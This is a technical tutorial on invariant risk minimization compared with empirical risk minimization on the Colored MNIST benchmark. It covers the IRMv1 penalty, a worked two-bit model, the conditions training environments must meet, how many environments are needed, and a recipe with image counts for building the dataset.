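# Invariant Risk Minimization on colored-digit benchmarks: building the environments and comparing it with empirical risk minimization

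## What invariant risk minimization tries to do, and the colored-digit test

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a machine-learning model on data from several sources to rely only on patterns that hold in every source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* as an alternative to empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary way of training, which pools all the data and minimizes the average loss. The standard test for comparing the two is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. In the training images, color predicts the label better than the digit does. In the test images, the link between color and label is reversed, so a model that learned color instead of the shapes of digits fails.

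### ERM and spurious features

The classic statement of ERM dates from 1991, when Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, described learning as the choice of a function $f$ from some given set. The best choice has the lowest risk, meaning the lowest expected loss over the distribution that produces inputs $x$ and labels $y$. Nobody knows that distribution, so ERM puts the average loss over the $n$ training examples in its place:

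$$\min_f \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Least squares and maximum likelihood are both cases of empirical risk minimization. The argument for it assumes, as Vapnik states at the start, that the inputs come from a fixed distribution and that the labels come from a fixed distribution given the inputs. If the data a model is used on come from a different distribution (a *distribution shift*), a low average training loss does not guarantee a low average loss on those data.

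Cows are the usual example. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed how a commercial image tagger labeled photos of them. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top label was "cow", with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels described water, sand and the absence of people, and did not include "cow". They then measured the effect of location with a classifier trained on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. The classifier got 19% of images wrong at the locations it had trained on and 41% wrong at new ones. The mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the gap.

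Arjovsky and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. A network can then reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". The background is a *spurious feature*, one whose relation to the label changes with the conditions under which the data were collected. Under empirical risk minimization (ERM), relying on the background is not a mistake, because it lowers the average loss. Once all the pictures are pooled, nothing in the data shows that the relation between background and label can change.

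*Invariant Risk Minimization* attributes part of the problem to shuffling. The handwritten digits in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the popular version mixed them so that the training and test sets would look alike. Mixing makes ERM's assumption true for the benchmark, but it also discards information about what stayed the same from writer to writer. IRM needs that information, so it starts by keeping the sources separate.

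### Environments and invariant predictors

An *environment* $e$ is a part of the data drawn under one set of conditions, with its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. The expected loss of a predictor $f$ in that environment is $R^e(f)$. The training data cover a few environments, and the aim is a low worst-case loss over a much larger family that includes environments nobody has sampled. In the cow example, 80% of the cows in one country might stand on grass and 90% in another. Grass is a strong clue in both countries, but the ten-point difference is evidence that the clue is unstable.

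The 2019 paper illustrates this with a small regression. Let $X_1$ be random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, let $Y$ equal $X_1$ plus independent noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ equal $Y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. $X_1$ is then a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. Regressing $Y$ on $X_2$ alone gives $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac12)$, which is about 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. With both variables available, least squares puts nearly all its weight on $X_2$ (coefficients of 0.91 and 0.95), because $X_2$ predicts $Y$ more accurately in these environments. In an environment where someone sets $X_2$ to a million, the least-squares rule makes very large errors, while the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ is as accurate as before.

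To turn this into a definition, split the predictor in two: a representation $\Phi$, which maps the input to features, and a classifier $w$ on top, which maps the features to a prediction. The representation *elicits an invariant predictor* $w \circ \Phi$ if one and the same $w$ is optimal in every environment at once:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e$$

For squared loss and cross-entropy, the definition has an equivalent form that is easier to check. Under these losses, the best prediction for an input with features $h$ is the average label among inputs with those features, $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$. One classifier can therefore be optimal in two environments only if those averages agree for every value $h$ that occurs in both. The condition puts no limit on the classifier at values that occur in only one environment, so the definition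 rules out little when the environments have little overlap.

Invariance alone is not enough to make a predictor useful. A representation that maps every image to the same number passes the test whenever the labels have the same average in each environment, and it predicts nothing. IRM therefore looks for the predictor with the lowest total training loss among those that pass:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every classifier } v \text{ and every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

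Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. The problem has an outer search over representations and, inside it, a separate search for the best classifier in each environment.

### From IRM to IRMv1

Solving this problem as written would be very slow. Checking the constraint for a single candidate $\Phi$ means training a new classifier to its optimum in every environment, and the check must be repeated at each step of the outer search. Arjovsky and colleagues made four changes to get a usable version, which they named IRMv1.

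*Invariant Risk Minimization* first replaces the constraint with a penalty. The objective to minimize becomes the sum over environments of $R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \cdot D(w, \Phi, e)$, where $D$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$. The *penalty weight* $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much $D$ counts relative to the ordinary loss.

The obvious choice for $D$, the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier, behaves badly. Suppose that in the regression above, the representation keeps $X_1$ as it is but multiplies $X_2$ by a number $c$, and the classifier is $w = (1, 0)$. The right value is $c = 0$, which drops $X_2$. But when $c$ is tiny but nonzero, the best classifier in each environment undoes the shrinking with an enormous weight on the second feature. The distance therefore grows without bound as $c$ approaches zero, then drops abruptly at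 $c = 0$. Worse, the distance gets smaller as $c$ moves away from zero, so minimizing it pushes the search in the wrong direction.

Their replacement measures how much $w$ violates the equations that define the optimum. In least squares, the best classifier satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$, and the new $D$ is the squared length of the difference between the two sides. In the same example, $D$ equals $\sigma^4 c^2$, which is smooth and convex in $c$, with its minimum at $c = 0$.

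Multiplying $\Phi$ by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing $w$ by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the penalty by a factor of $\gamma^2$, so an optimizer could make the penalty vanish this way. The fix is to hold $w$ at one value instead of training it. This doesn't limit the predictor, since $\Phi$ can absorb whatever $w$ would have done. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that $w$ can be a single number, and they set it to 1.0. From here on, $\Phi$ is the whole predictor and outputs the score itself, while $w$ is a dummy classifier.

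The last change extends the penalty beyond least squares. The violation of the least-squares equations is, up to a constant, the gradient of the squared loss with respect to $w$. Any other convex loss, such as cross-entropy, has such a gradient too, so it can take the same place:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \cdot \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big] \qquad \text{(IRMv1)}$$

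The gradient measures how the loss in environment $e$ changes when all the model's outputs are multiplied by $w$ and $w$ moves slightly away from 1. It is negative if larger outputs would lower the loss, positive if smaller outputs would, and zero if no small rescaling would help. *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) similarly describes the penalty as capturing how much scaling the representation locally could improve it. A spurious feature justifies more confident predictions in one environment than in another, so a model that relies on it has outputs that are too large or too small in at least one environment.

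The penalty has to square each environment's gradient separately. At the ERM solution, the gradients of equally weighted environments add up to zero, because the scale is already optimal for the pooled data. A penalty on the pooled gradient would therefore be zero at that solution and leave it unchanged.

With $\lambda = 0$ the formula is ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit it approaches the hard constraint in its scalar form. Values in between trade accuracy on the training environments against invariance. Training uses small random batches, whose gradients are noisy, and squaring a noisy gradient overestimates the penalty on average. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two separate batches of the same environment, which gives an unbiased estimate.

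*Invariant Risk Minimization* acknowledges the compromises in its method. The penalized problem is not convex even in the linear case, so the result can depend on where training starts. The scalar check also differs from the definition of an invariant predictor, since it tests only the effect of rescaling. The paper left open whether some predictors could pass the check without being invariant, and it turned out that some can.

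### Colored MNIST and the 2019 results

Colored MNIST recreates the cow-and-grass problem in a setting where the experimenter controls every probability. Arjovsky and colleagues gave each MNIST image a binary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and then flipped a quarter of the labels at random (the *label noise*, $\alpha = 0.25$). They colored each image red or green according to its final label, then switched the color with probability $p_e$, the *color flip rate*. The flip rate was 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. A guess from color alone is therefore right 80% and 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. A guess from the digit is right 75% of the time in all three environments, which is the highest accuracy an invariant predictor can reach.

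*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, 2022) gives the digit's correlation with the label as 0.5 in every environment, and color's as 0.6 and 0.8 in the training environments and −0.8 in the test environment. The label noise makes the task hard for ERM. Without it, the digit would predict the label perfectly, and a model could reach zero training error from the digit alone.

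The networks in the 2019 experiment were small and fully connected. The accuracies below are percentages, given as means and standard deviations over ten runs. The grayscale baseline is a network trained with ERM on uncolored images, and the last two rows are theoretical values.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
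| Grayscale baseline | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

This is the founding result for IRM. The method produced a network that mostly ignored color, even though color predicted the label better than digit shape did in both training environments. The network trained with ERM scored far below chance at test time.

The best rule that uses only digit class and color always follows color and scores 85% on the two training environments together. The ERM network scored 87.4%, which suggests that it had also memorized some individual training images. IRM scored about six points below the grayscale baseline on the test environment, and its results varied much more from run to run. When Arjovsky and colleagues plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the model's output, the curves for the three environments were much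 closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they still diverged at the extremes. They suspected that too few images produce these extreme outputs for the method to detect small differences.

Later work disputed how far the result carries. One complaint concerns how the experimenters chose the settings. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the IRM settings had been picked with the test environment in view and the ERM settings had not, which favors IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on the original IRM paper, showed how much this can matter. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, they ran nine training methods under equal conditions and held out each of the three color environments in turn. IRM had an advantage over ERM only when they chose settings on data from the test environment, in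 which case IRM averaged 70.2% accuracy and ERM 58.5%. When they chose settings on data from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% and ERM 52.0%.

Optimization is a second source of doubt. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the original paper, got only 54.0% on the test environment from IRMv1 when the network started from random weights, and 68.9% when they first trained it with ERM for a well-chosen number of passes. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) goes further and concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the invariance it is meant to produce.

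Other evidence favors IRM. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), which describes IRM's practical value as still heavily debated, compared it with ERM on nine text-classification tasks. Each task had two training environments and a planted shortcut that reversed at test time. IRM beat ERM on all nine by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data. The tasks closely resemble Colored MNIST in design, and only a linear layer was trained on top of a frozen language model, so the results are better evidence about IRM under conditions that suit it than about IRM in general. Colored MNIST is also still in use. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes among its tests a variant with odd and even digits in place of low and high ones.

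### The two-bit model

Much of the argument about IRM can be settled by hand, because Colored MNIST contains a much smaller problem. Kamath and colleagues reduced each image to two values, the digit class $X_1$ (low or high) and the color $X_2$. Both values and the label $Y$ are either +1 or −1, and the two labels are equally likely. The digit class $X_1$ differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$, and the color $X_2$ differs from $Y$ with probability $p_e$. For a network that could classify every digit perfectly, Colored MNIST is equivalent to this *two-bit model*.

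Take squared loss with a factor of one half, which keeps the algebra tidy, and consider a predictor that uses color alone, $\Phi = c \cdot X_2$. The number $c$ is its confidence. Multiply the output by $w$ and expand the loss in environment $e$:

$$R^e(w \cdot \Phi) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w c X_2 - Y)^2\big] = \tfrac12\big(w^2c^2 - 2wc\,\mathbb{E}[X_2 Y] + 1\big)$$

The squares of $X_2$ and $Y$ are always 1, which is why they drop out. The product $X_2 Y$ is +1 when color and label match and −1 when they do not, so its average is $(1 - p_e) - p_e = 1 - 2p_e$. Differentiate with respect to $w$ and set $w = 1$:

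$$\nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e = c^2 - c\,(1 - 2p_e)$$

This is zero at $c = 0$ in both environments, and also at $c = 0.8$ for $p_e = 0.1$ and at $c = 0.6$ for $p_e = 0.2$. Each nonzero solution is the average label among images of one color in that environment, consistent with the definition of invariance above. Because these averages differ, only $c = 0$ satisfies both environments, and that predictor ignores color and always outputs zero.

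In the same calculation for the digit alone, $\Phi = d \cdot X_1$, the label noise replaces the color flip rate, and the gradient is $d^2 - d(1 - 2\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the gradient is zero at $d = 0.5$. It does not depend on $p_e$, so $0.5 \cdot X_1$ has zero gradient in both training environments and in the test environment.

The table compares these predictors with the ERM solution that Kamath and colleagues worked out for the same two environments. That solution uses both bits. It outputs ±0.89 when digit and color agree and ±0.31 when they disagree. When they disagree, the sign follows the color.

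| Predictor | Loss, $p_e = 0.1$ | Loss, $p_e = 0.2$ | Gradient, $p_e = 0.1$ | Gradient, $p_e = 0.2$ | Loss in test, $p_e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| $0.7 \cdot X_2$ (color only) | 0.185 | 0.325 | −0.070 | +0.070 | 1.305 |
| $0.5 \cdot X_1$ (digit only) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| ERM on both bits | 0.167 | 0.269 | −0.042 | +0.042 | 0.985 |

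The color-only row uses $c = 0.7$, the best single value for the two environments pooled. This value is too low where color is right 90% of the time and too high where color is right 80% of the time, so the two gradients cancel, as they do for ERM. In the test environment, the ERM predictor has the wrong sign 90% of the time, and its loss is nearly double that of always predicting zero.

The gradients are also small. Over the two training environments, the ERM predictor's squared gradients add up to only 0.0036, while its losses add up to 0.436, against 0.750 for the digit-only predictor. The digit-only predictor therefore ranks above the ERM predictor under the IRMv1 formula only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 87. Predictors that use color slightly less than the ERM predictor does can still rank above the digit-only predictor at larger $\lambda$. Kamath and colleagues used $\lambda = 10^6$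 when they compared trained networks by this formula.

On these original settings, they found that the scalar version of IRM selects $0.5 \cdot X_1$ when its constraint is strictly enforced. At other noise levels, it can select a predictor that still uses color. The calculation also depends on the two flip rates being different. If both training environments had used $p_e = 0.1$, the color predictor $0.8 \cdot X_2$ would have had zero gradient in both and a lower loss than the digit predictor, so IRM would not have rejected it.

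## What must stay the same between environments and what must differ

The environments must meet three conditions. The label must depend on the digit in the same way in every environment. The relation between color and label must differ from one environment to another. The environments must also share some feature values, because IRM compares average labels only at values that occur in more than one environment.

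### A stable relation between digit and label

Arjovsky and colleagues state the stability condition in terms of causes. They describe the data with a *structural equation model*, a list of equations that each define one variable in terms of its direct causes and some random noise. In Colored MNIST, the digit determines the label and the label determines the color, with some labels and some colors flipped at random. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations, which creates a new environment.

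An intervention is *valid* if it does not change the average label given the label's direct causes, keeps the noise around that average within a finite range, and creates no loop in which a variable causes itself. This means an experimenter may change anything except the rule that turns digits into labels. Changing the color flip rate from 0.1 to 0.2 or 0.9 is valid. Changing the mix of digits is also valid, because a 7 still gets the label 1 three times out of four.

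The label noise $\alpha$ must stay the same in every environment here, although the definition seems to allow it to vary. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately let the amount of noise vary, whereas an earlier method, from *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015), requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment. The looser rule does no harm in a regression, because extra noise doesn't change the average outcome. But when the label is +1 or −1, the average label given the digit is $\pm(1 - 2\alpha)$, so raising $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 0.30 reduces its size from 0.5 to 0.4. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter condition, under which both the average and the variance of the label must stay fixed given the stable features. For a two-valued label, fixing the average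 also fixes the variance.

### A color link that varies

The environments must differ in how color relates to the label. Other differences, even large ones, don't help IRM. Suppose the color flip rate is 0.1 in both environments, but one has mostly low digits and the other mostly high ones. Among images with a high digit and the matching color, the average label is 0.93 in both environments. Among images with a high digit and the other color, it is −0.5 in both. A predictor that uses digit and color together is therefore optimal in both environments, so IRM does not favor one that uses the digit alone.

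How much the environments must differ depends partly on sample size. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a linear model with Gaussian data. It measures diversity by $\gamma$, how far the spurious features' averages, given the stable features, move between environments. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. If $\gamma$ is above zero, the sample needed per environment is proportional to $1/(\gamma^2 E)$, where $E$ is the number of environments, in the class of problems for which the paper derives a rate. Doubling $\gamma$ cuts the data needed to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments at the same $\gamma$ halves the sample needed in each, so the total stays the same.

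These rates may not carry over to a neural network on images, but the direction agrees with experiment. Choe and colleagues varied the gap between the two color flip rates and found that IRM's accuracy rose as the gap widened. Zhou and colleagues also propose a simple check to run before attributing a failure to the optimizer. They compute each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, subtract the lowest value from the highest, and use the median of these ranges over all features as a summary. In the original Colored MNIST, the range is 0.2 for color and 0 for digit class.

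Varying one spurious feature's correlation with the label widely across environments does not help IRM reject another spurious feature. If each image also had a thin frame whose style matched the label 90% of the time in both training environments, IRM would keep using the frame however much the color correlation varied, because the data would give no evidence that the frame was spurious. The theory of Zhou and colleagues has the same limit, since one feature can make $\gamma$ large while others hardly vary. To identify all the spurious features, the environments must differ along every spurious direction.

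### Feature values in common

Even when stability and diversity both hold, IRM can learn to rely on color if the network can identify which environment an image came from. For example, one environment could have $p_e = 0.1$ and contain only the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6, while the other has $p_e = 0.2$ and contains only 2, 3, 7 and 8. The label rule is the same in both, and the color link differs. A network that recognizes digits can identify the environment from the shape and output $0.8 \cdot X_2$ for the first group of digits and $0.6 \cdot X_2$ for the second, where $X_2$ is the color. The IRMv1 gradient is zero in each environment at these outputs. The losses are 0.18 and 0.32, for a total of 0.50, compared with 0.75 for the predictor that uses only digit class. IRM therefore selects the predictor that uses color, which fails when the colors reverse.

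Kamath and colleagues describe the same weakness in an example from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020), where a representation can memorize environments that barely overlap. Giving each environment its own color palette causes a similar problem.

Depending on the task, the stable features in the test environment may also need to overlap with those in training. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) report that IRM can succeed at linear regression even if the stable features take values at test time that never occurred in training, but that no algorithm can guarantee success at linear classification without overlap in those features. A regression line fitted on one range of data fixes the slope everywhere, whereas a boundary between two separate clusters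 can tilt in many ways without misclassifying any training point, and the tilt matters when new points fall elsewhere. Colored MNIST has the necessary overlap because all ten digits appear in all three environments. A version that kept 4 and 9 for the test would instead test generalization to unseen digits.

### Splitting pooled data

Many datasets arrive already mixed, and dividing them afterwards may not work. For example, in a pooled version of Colored MNIST with $\alpha = 0.25$ and a color flip rate of 0.15 (the average of the two training environments' rates), three obvious ways of dividing the data all fail.

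A random split produces two environments with the same distribution, so with unlimited data IRM and ERM give the same solution. When 50,000 images are split in half, chance makes the color flip rates differ by about 0.3 percentage points and the label noise rates by about 0.4. These differences make IRM penalize use of the digit at least as much as use of color.

Splitting by label puts one class in each environment. The best classifier always predicts +1 in the first and −1 in the second, regardless of the image. All four combinations of digit class and color occur in both environments, so no classifier can be optimal in both, and even a constant prediction fails the exact definition. Training with IRMv1 does not reveal this problem. In the two-bit model the two classes are mirror images, so the ERM predictor has the same gradient in each environment. The two gradients also sum to zero,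 as they always do for ERM with equally weighted environments, so both are zero and IRMv1 returns the ERM solution.

A split by color looks more promising, since color is the feature to get rid of, and it does the most damage. Suppose red goes with label 1. Among high digits, which point to label 1, three quarters of all images do have that label. Of these images, a fraction $0.75 \times 0.85$ have label 1 and are red, and a fraction $0.25 \times 0.15$ have label 0 and are red. The share with label 1 among red high digits is therefore

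$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.85}{0.75 \times 0.85 + 0.25 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.6375}{0.675} = 94.4\%$$

Among green high digits it is $0.1125/0.325$, or 34.6%. The table gives the share of images with label 1 in each group.

| Digit | Red environment | Green environment | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (5 to 9) | 94.4% | 34.6% | 75% |
| Low (0 to 4) | 65.4% | 5.6% | 25% |

Splitting the images by color makes the relation between digit and label, which was the same everywhere before, differ by 60 percentage points between environments. Color is an effect of the label, so selecting images by color also selects on whether the label was flipped. A green high digit, for example, more likely than not has a flipped label. Color is constant within each environment, so its relation to the label is never compared across environments. Under the exact definition, IRM rejects the predictor that uses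 only the digit. It accepts the predictor that uses both digit and color, because no combination of the two occurs in both environments. That predictor is again the ERM solution.

Peters and colleagues give a rule that excludes the last two splits. Data may be divided by any variable that is neither the label nor a direct or indirect effect of the label. A variable that precedes the label in time, such as who wrote the digit, qualifies. Given its causes, the label is independent of every such variable, so the split does not change the stable relation. A split that follows the rule is not necessarily useful, and Peters and colleagues leave open how much it can reveal. A random split follows the rule, and so does a split by digit class. The split by digit class fails because one environment has only low digits and the other only high ones. Without overlap, a predictor that uses both bits passes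 the invariance test without any comparison between the environments. Algorithms that infer environments from pooled data run into the same difficulty.

### Label noise that varies a little

Real data will rarely satisfy the stability condition exactly. Arjovsky and colleagues expected IRM to tolerate small violations because its penalty changes smoothly with the data, whereas a method based on hypothesis tests accepts or rejects a set of features at a threshold.

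Choe and colleagues tested this by giving the two training environments different label noise. They kept the color flip rates at 0.2 and 0.1 and the average label noise at 0.25, which was also the label noise in the test environment. They varied the gap between the two noise rates from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01, with ten runs at each step. At a gap of 0.5, the digit completely determines the label in one environment and is unrelated to it in the other.

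IRMv1 reached 66.2% accuracy on the test environment with no noise gap and 70.4% with a gap of 0.05. Choe and colleagues do not explain this rise, and no argument about invariance predicts it, but it shows that IRMv1 can tolerate a moderate violation. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the noise gap reached 0.1, the same as the gap between the color flip rates. At larger noise gaps, it kept falling toward ERM's accuracy as the network came to rely on color.

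This pattern makes sense if the penalty measures only how much each relation varies. At a noise gap of 0.1, the average label given a high digit is 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. Given the color red, the averages are 0.8 and 0.6. Both relations move by 0.2, so the penalty does not favor the digit over the color. Choe and colleagues guess that at this gap the network either discards both features or gives them equal weight. The two-bit model allows both outcomes, at least among predictors that are weighted sums of the digit class $X_1$ and the color $X_2$. If the environment with noisier colors also has the noisier labels, the only sums with zero gradient in both environments are zero and a very weak one, about $-0.08 \cdot X_1 + 0.07 \cdot X_2$. If the noisier colors come with the cleaner labels, the nonzero solution is about $0.48 \cdot X_1 + 0.40 \cdot X_2$, which weights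 the two almost equally.

A benchmark builder who lets the label noise vary between environments should keep that variation well below the color gap. For data in which the label rule changes substantially, *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) proposes splitting the label's distribution into one part that stays fixed across environments and one that does not depend on the label. The method also needs unlabeled data from the test environment.

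### How many environments

One environment is never enough, because the method relies on differences between environments. Merging environments gives larger samples but removes some of those differences. Peters and colleagues describe pooling as giving up identifiability to gain statistical power. Pooling the two color environments, for example, leaves a single flip rate of 0.15.

For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues proved how many environments are sufficient. In their theorem, the outcome is a linear function of some hidden stable features plus independent noise, and the observed inputs are a linear mixture of the stable features and spurious ones. Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation $\Phi$, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. If there are more than

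$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments in *linear general position*, a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all valid environments.

The proof supposes that a predictor passes in every training environment without being the right one. Each environment then gives a vector, computed from its covariances and the predictor's error, that $\Phi$ must map to zero. A representation of rank $r$ can map at most $d - r$ independent directions to zero, so if the vectors span more than $d - r$ directions, the wrong predictor cannot have passed. General position is the assumption that they do, for every possible wrong predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues also show that, with enough environments, this assumption fails only for a vanishingly small set of covariance matrices. Two random halves of one dataset belong to that set because their covariances are equal.

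An image of 14 by 14 pixels in two color channels has 392 inputs, so a representation that keeps a single feature would need more than 783 environments, and one that keeps 196 features would need more than 198. For polynomial relations, the number of environments that Ahuja, Wang and colleagues require grows as the number of inputs raised to the degree of the polynomial.

In the two-bit model, Kamath and colleagues proved that any two environments with different color flip rates are enough. For the gradient condition behind IRMv1, the proof takes a few lines. The probability of each combination of digit, color and label is a straight-line function of $p_e$, so for any fixed predictor the gradient has the form $F + p_e G$. A straight line that is zero at two different points is zero everywhere. A predictor that passes at 0.1 and 0.2 therefore passes at 0.9 and at every other flip rate. (Passing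 does not always mean ignoring color, so this settles which predictors qualify and leaves open whether they are good ones.)

They checked every case under the exact definition. The model has only four possible inputs, and a representation only determines which of them are treated alike. Four inputs can form fifteen groups, five of which have an average label that does not depend on $p_e$. Only three representations use those groups alone: one puts all the inputs in a single group, one separates them by digit class, and one separates them by whether digit and color agree. The first and third lead to a prediction of zero, so the only useful invariant predictor is the one based on the digit.

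The theorem and the two-bit result do not conflict. The theorem gives a number of environments that is sufficient for any linear mixture, even when the environments differ in many ways at once. As Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, it does not show that fewer must fail. Their own count, for a different model, depends on the number of spurious features. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. In one of their regression experiments, with 20 inputs (ten causes of the outcome and ten effects) and only three environments, IRM recovered the weights more accurately than ERM in every variant they tried. The two-bit model also falls outside the theorem's assumptions, because it flips signs rather than adding independent noise.

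Colored MNIST needs few environments because only one number, $p_e$, changes between them. Every average over an environment is a linear function of $p_e$, so a third flip rate adds no constraint beyond those from the first two. Environments that differ only in $p_e$ span at most two of the directions counted in the theorem, so adding more of them would never put them in general position for a representation that discards much of a 392-input image.

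Adding more environments within the same range of flip rates did not improve test accuracy in experiments by Choe and colleagues. They trained IRMv1 with flip rates spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, and test accuracy was 70.1% with 2 environments, 69.6% with 3, 68.3% with 5 and 68.4% with 10. They suspect that the slight decline comes from the smaller average gap between environments.

Two environments can also be enough in problems larger than the two-bit one, if the probabilities vary regularly enough between environments. Kamath and colleagues considered problems with finitely many inputs and labels in which the probabilities are *analytic* functions of some parameters, which means that their behavior on a small range determines their behavior everywhere. Under the exact definition, almost any two environments from such a family are enough. For the gradient condition, their general proof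 needs a continuous range of environments. If the probabilities are merely continuous functions of the parameters, even the exact definition can fail. They constructed a family in which training on every parameter value between 0 and 0.25 does not rule out a predictor that stops being invariant at larger values.

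## Building a split with mixed colors in skewed ratios

The original Colored MNIST is a *mixed-color split*, meaning that both colors occur with each label in every environment, in skewed ratios such as 90 to 10 and 80 to 20. All four combinations of digit class and color appear in both training environments, so IRM can compare each combination's average label between them. The split takes about ten lines of code, but small departures from the recipe, such as drawing the color one step too early, produce a dataset that looks the same and tests something else.

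### The recipe

The steps below come from Arjovsky and colleagues. The dataset sizes come from Choe and colleagues, who randomly divide 50,000 training images among the environments and test on 10,000 others.

```
divide 50,000 images at random into two groups of 25,000
set aside 10,000 other images for the test
flip rates p_e: 0.2 (group 1), 0.1 (group 2), 0.9 (test)

for each environment e, for each image x showing digit d:
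    y0 = 1 if d >= 5 else 0          # label derived from the digit
    y  = y0 XOR Bernoulli(0.25)      # label noise
    z  = y  XOR Bernoulli(p_e)       # color, drawn from the noisy label
    paint x red if z = 1, green if z = 0
    store the painted image and y
```

`XOR Bernoulli(q)` means "flip this bit with probability q". A painted image is a two-channel array with the gray digit in the channel for its color and zeros in the other. The learner gets the painted image, the label $y$ and the environment number, but never $y_0$. The code should draw the random flips once and store the result. If it redraws them on every pass through the data, the network cannot memorize individual noisy labels, and its scores are no longer comparable with published ones. The code should also apply the label noise to the test images.

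The order of the steps matters most when the code draws the color. If it draws the color from the clean label $y_0$, or equivalently flips the label after painting, the color matches the final label with probability $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.70$ at $p_e = 0.1$ and 0.65 at $p_e = 0.2$. Color is then a weaker cue to the final label than the digit, which matches it 75% of the time.

This faulty version also makes color a noisy copy of the digit class, so color adds nothing about the label once the digit is known. A high digit has label 1 with probability 0.75 whether the image is red or green, in both training and test. The best predictor on the pooled data therefore uses the digit alone, and ERM should fail only on digits that the network cannot read. In the correct version, color combined with the digit gives some evidence of whether the label was flipped.

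The images have to be divided into environments before they are colored. Coloring them all at a single flip rate and then dividing them gives two random halves of one dataset, which IRM cannot use. Dividing first also keeps each handwritten image in only one environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider it a leak of test data when the same images appear in both training and test environments.

### Counting the images

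Each image falls into one of four groups, depending on whether its digit and its color match its final label. Label flips and color flips are independent, so the expected size of each group is the product of the two corresponding probabilities and the number of images. In the environment with $p_e = 0.1$, for example, we expect both to match in $0.75 \times 0.9 \times 25{,}000 = 16{,}875$ images.

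| | Training, $p_e = 0.1$ | Training, $p_e = 0.2$ | Test, $p_e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and color both match the label | 16,875 | 15,000 | 750 |
| Only the digit matches | 1,875 | 3,750 | 6,750 |
| Only the color matches | 5,625 | 5,000 | 250 |
| Neither matches | 625 | 1,250 | 2,250 |
| Total | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy of a color-only rule | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Accuracy of a digit-only rule | 75% | 75% | 75% |

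A color-only rule correctly classifies the images in the first and third rows, which make up 22,500 of the 25,000 images (90%) in the $p_e = 0.1$ environment. A digit-only rule correctly classifies the images in the first and second rows, which make up 75% of the images in every environment.

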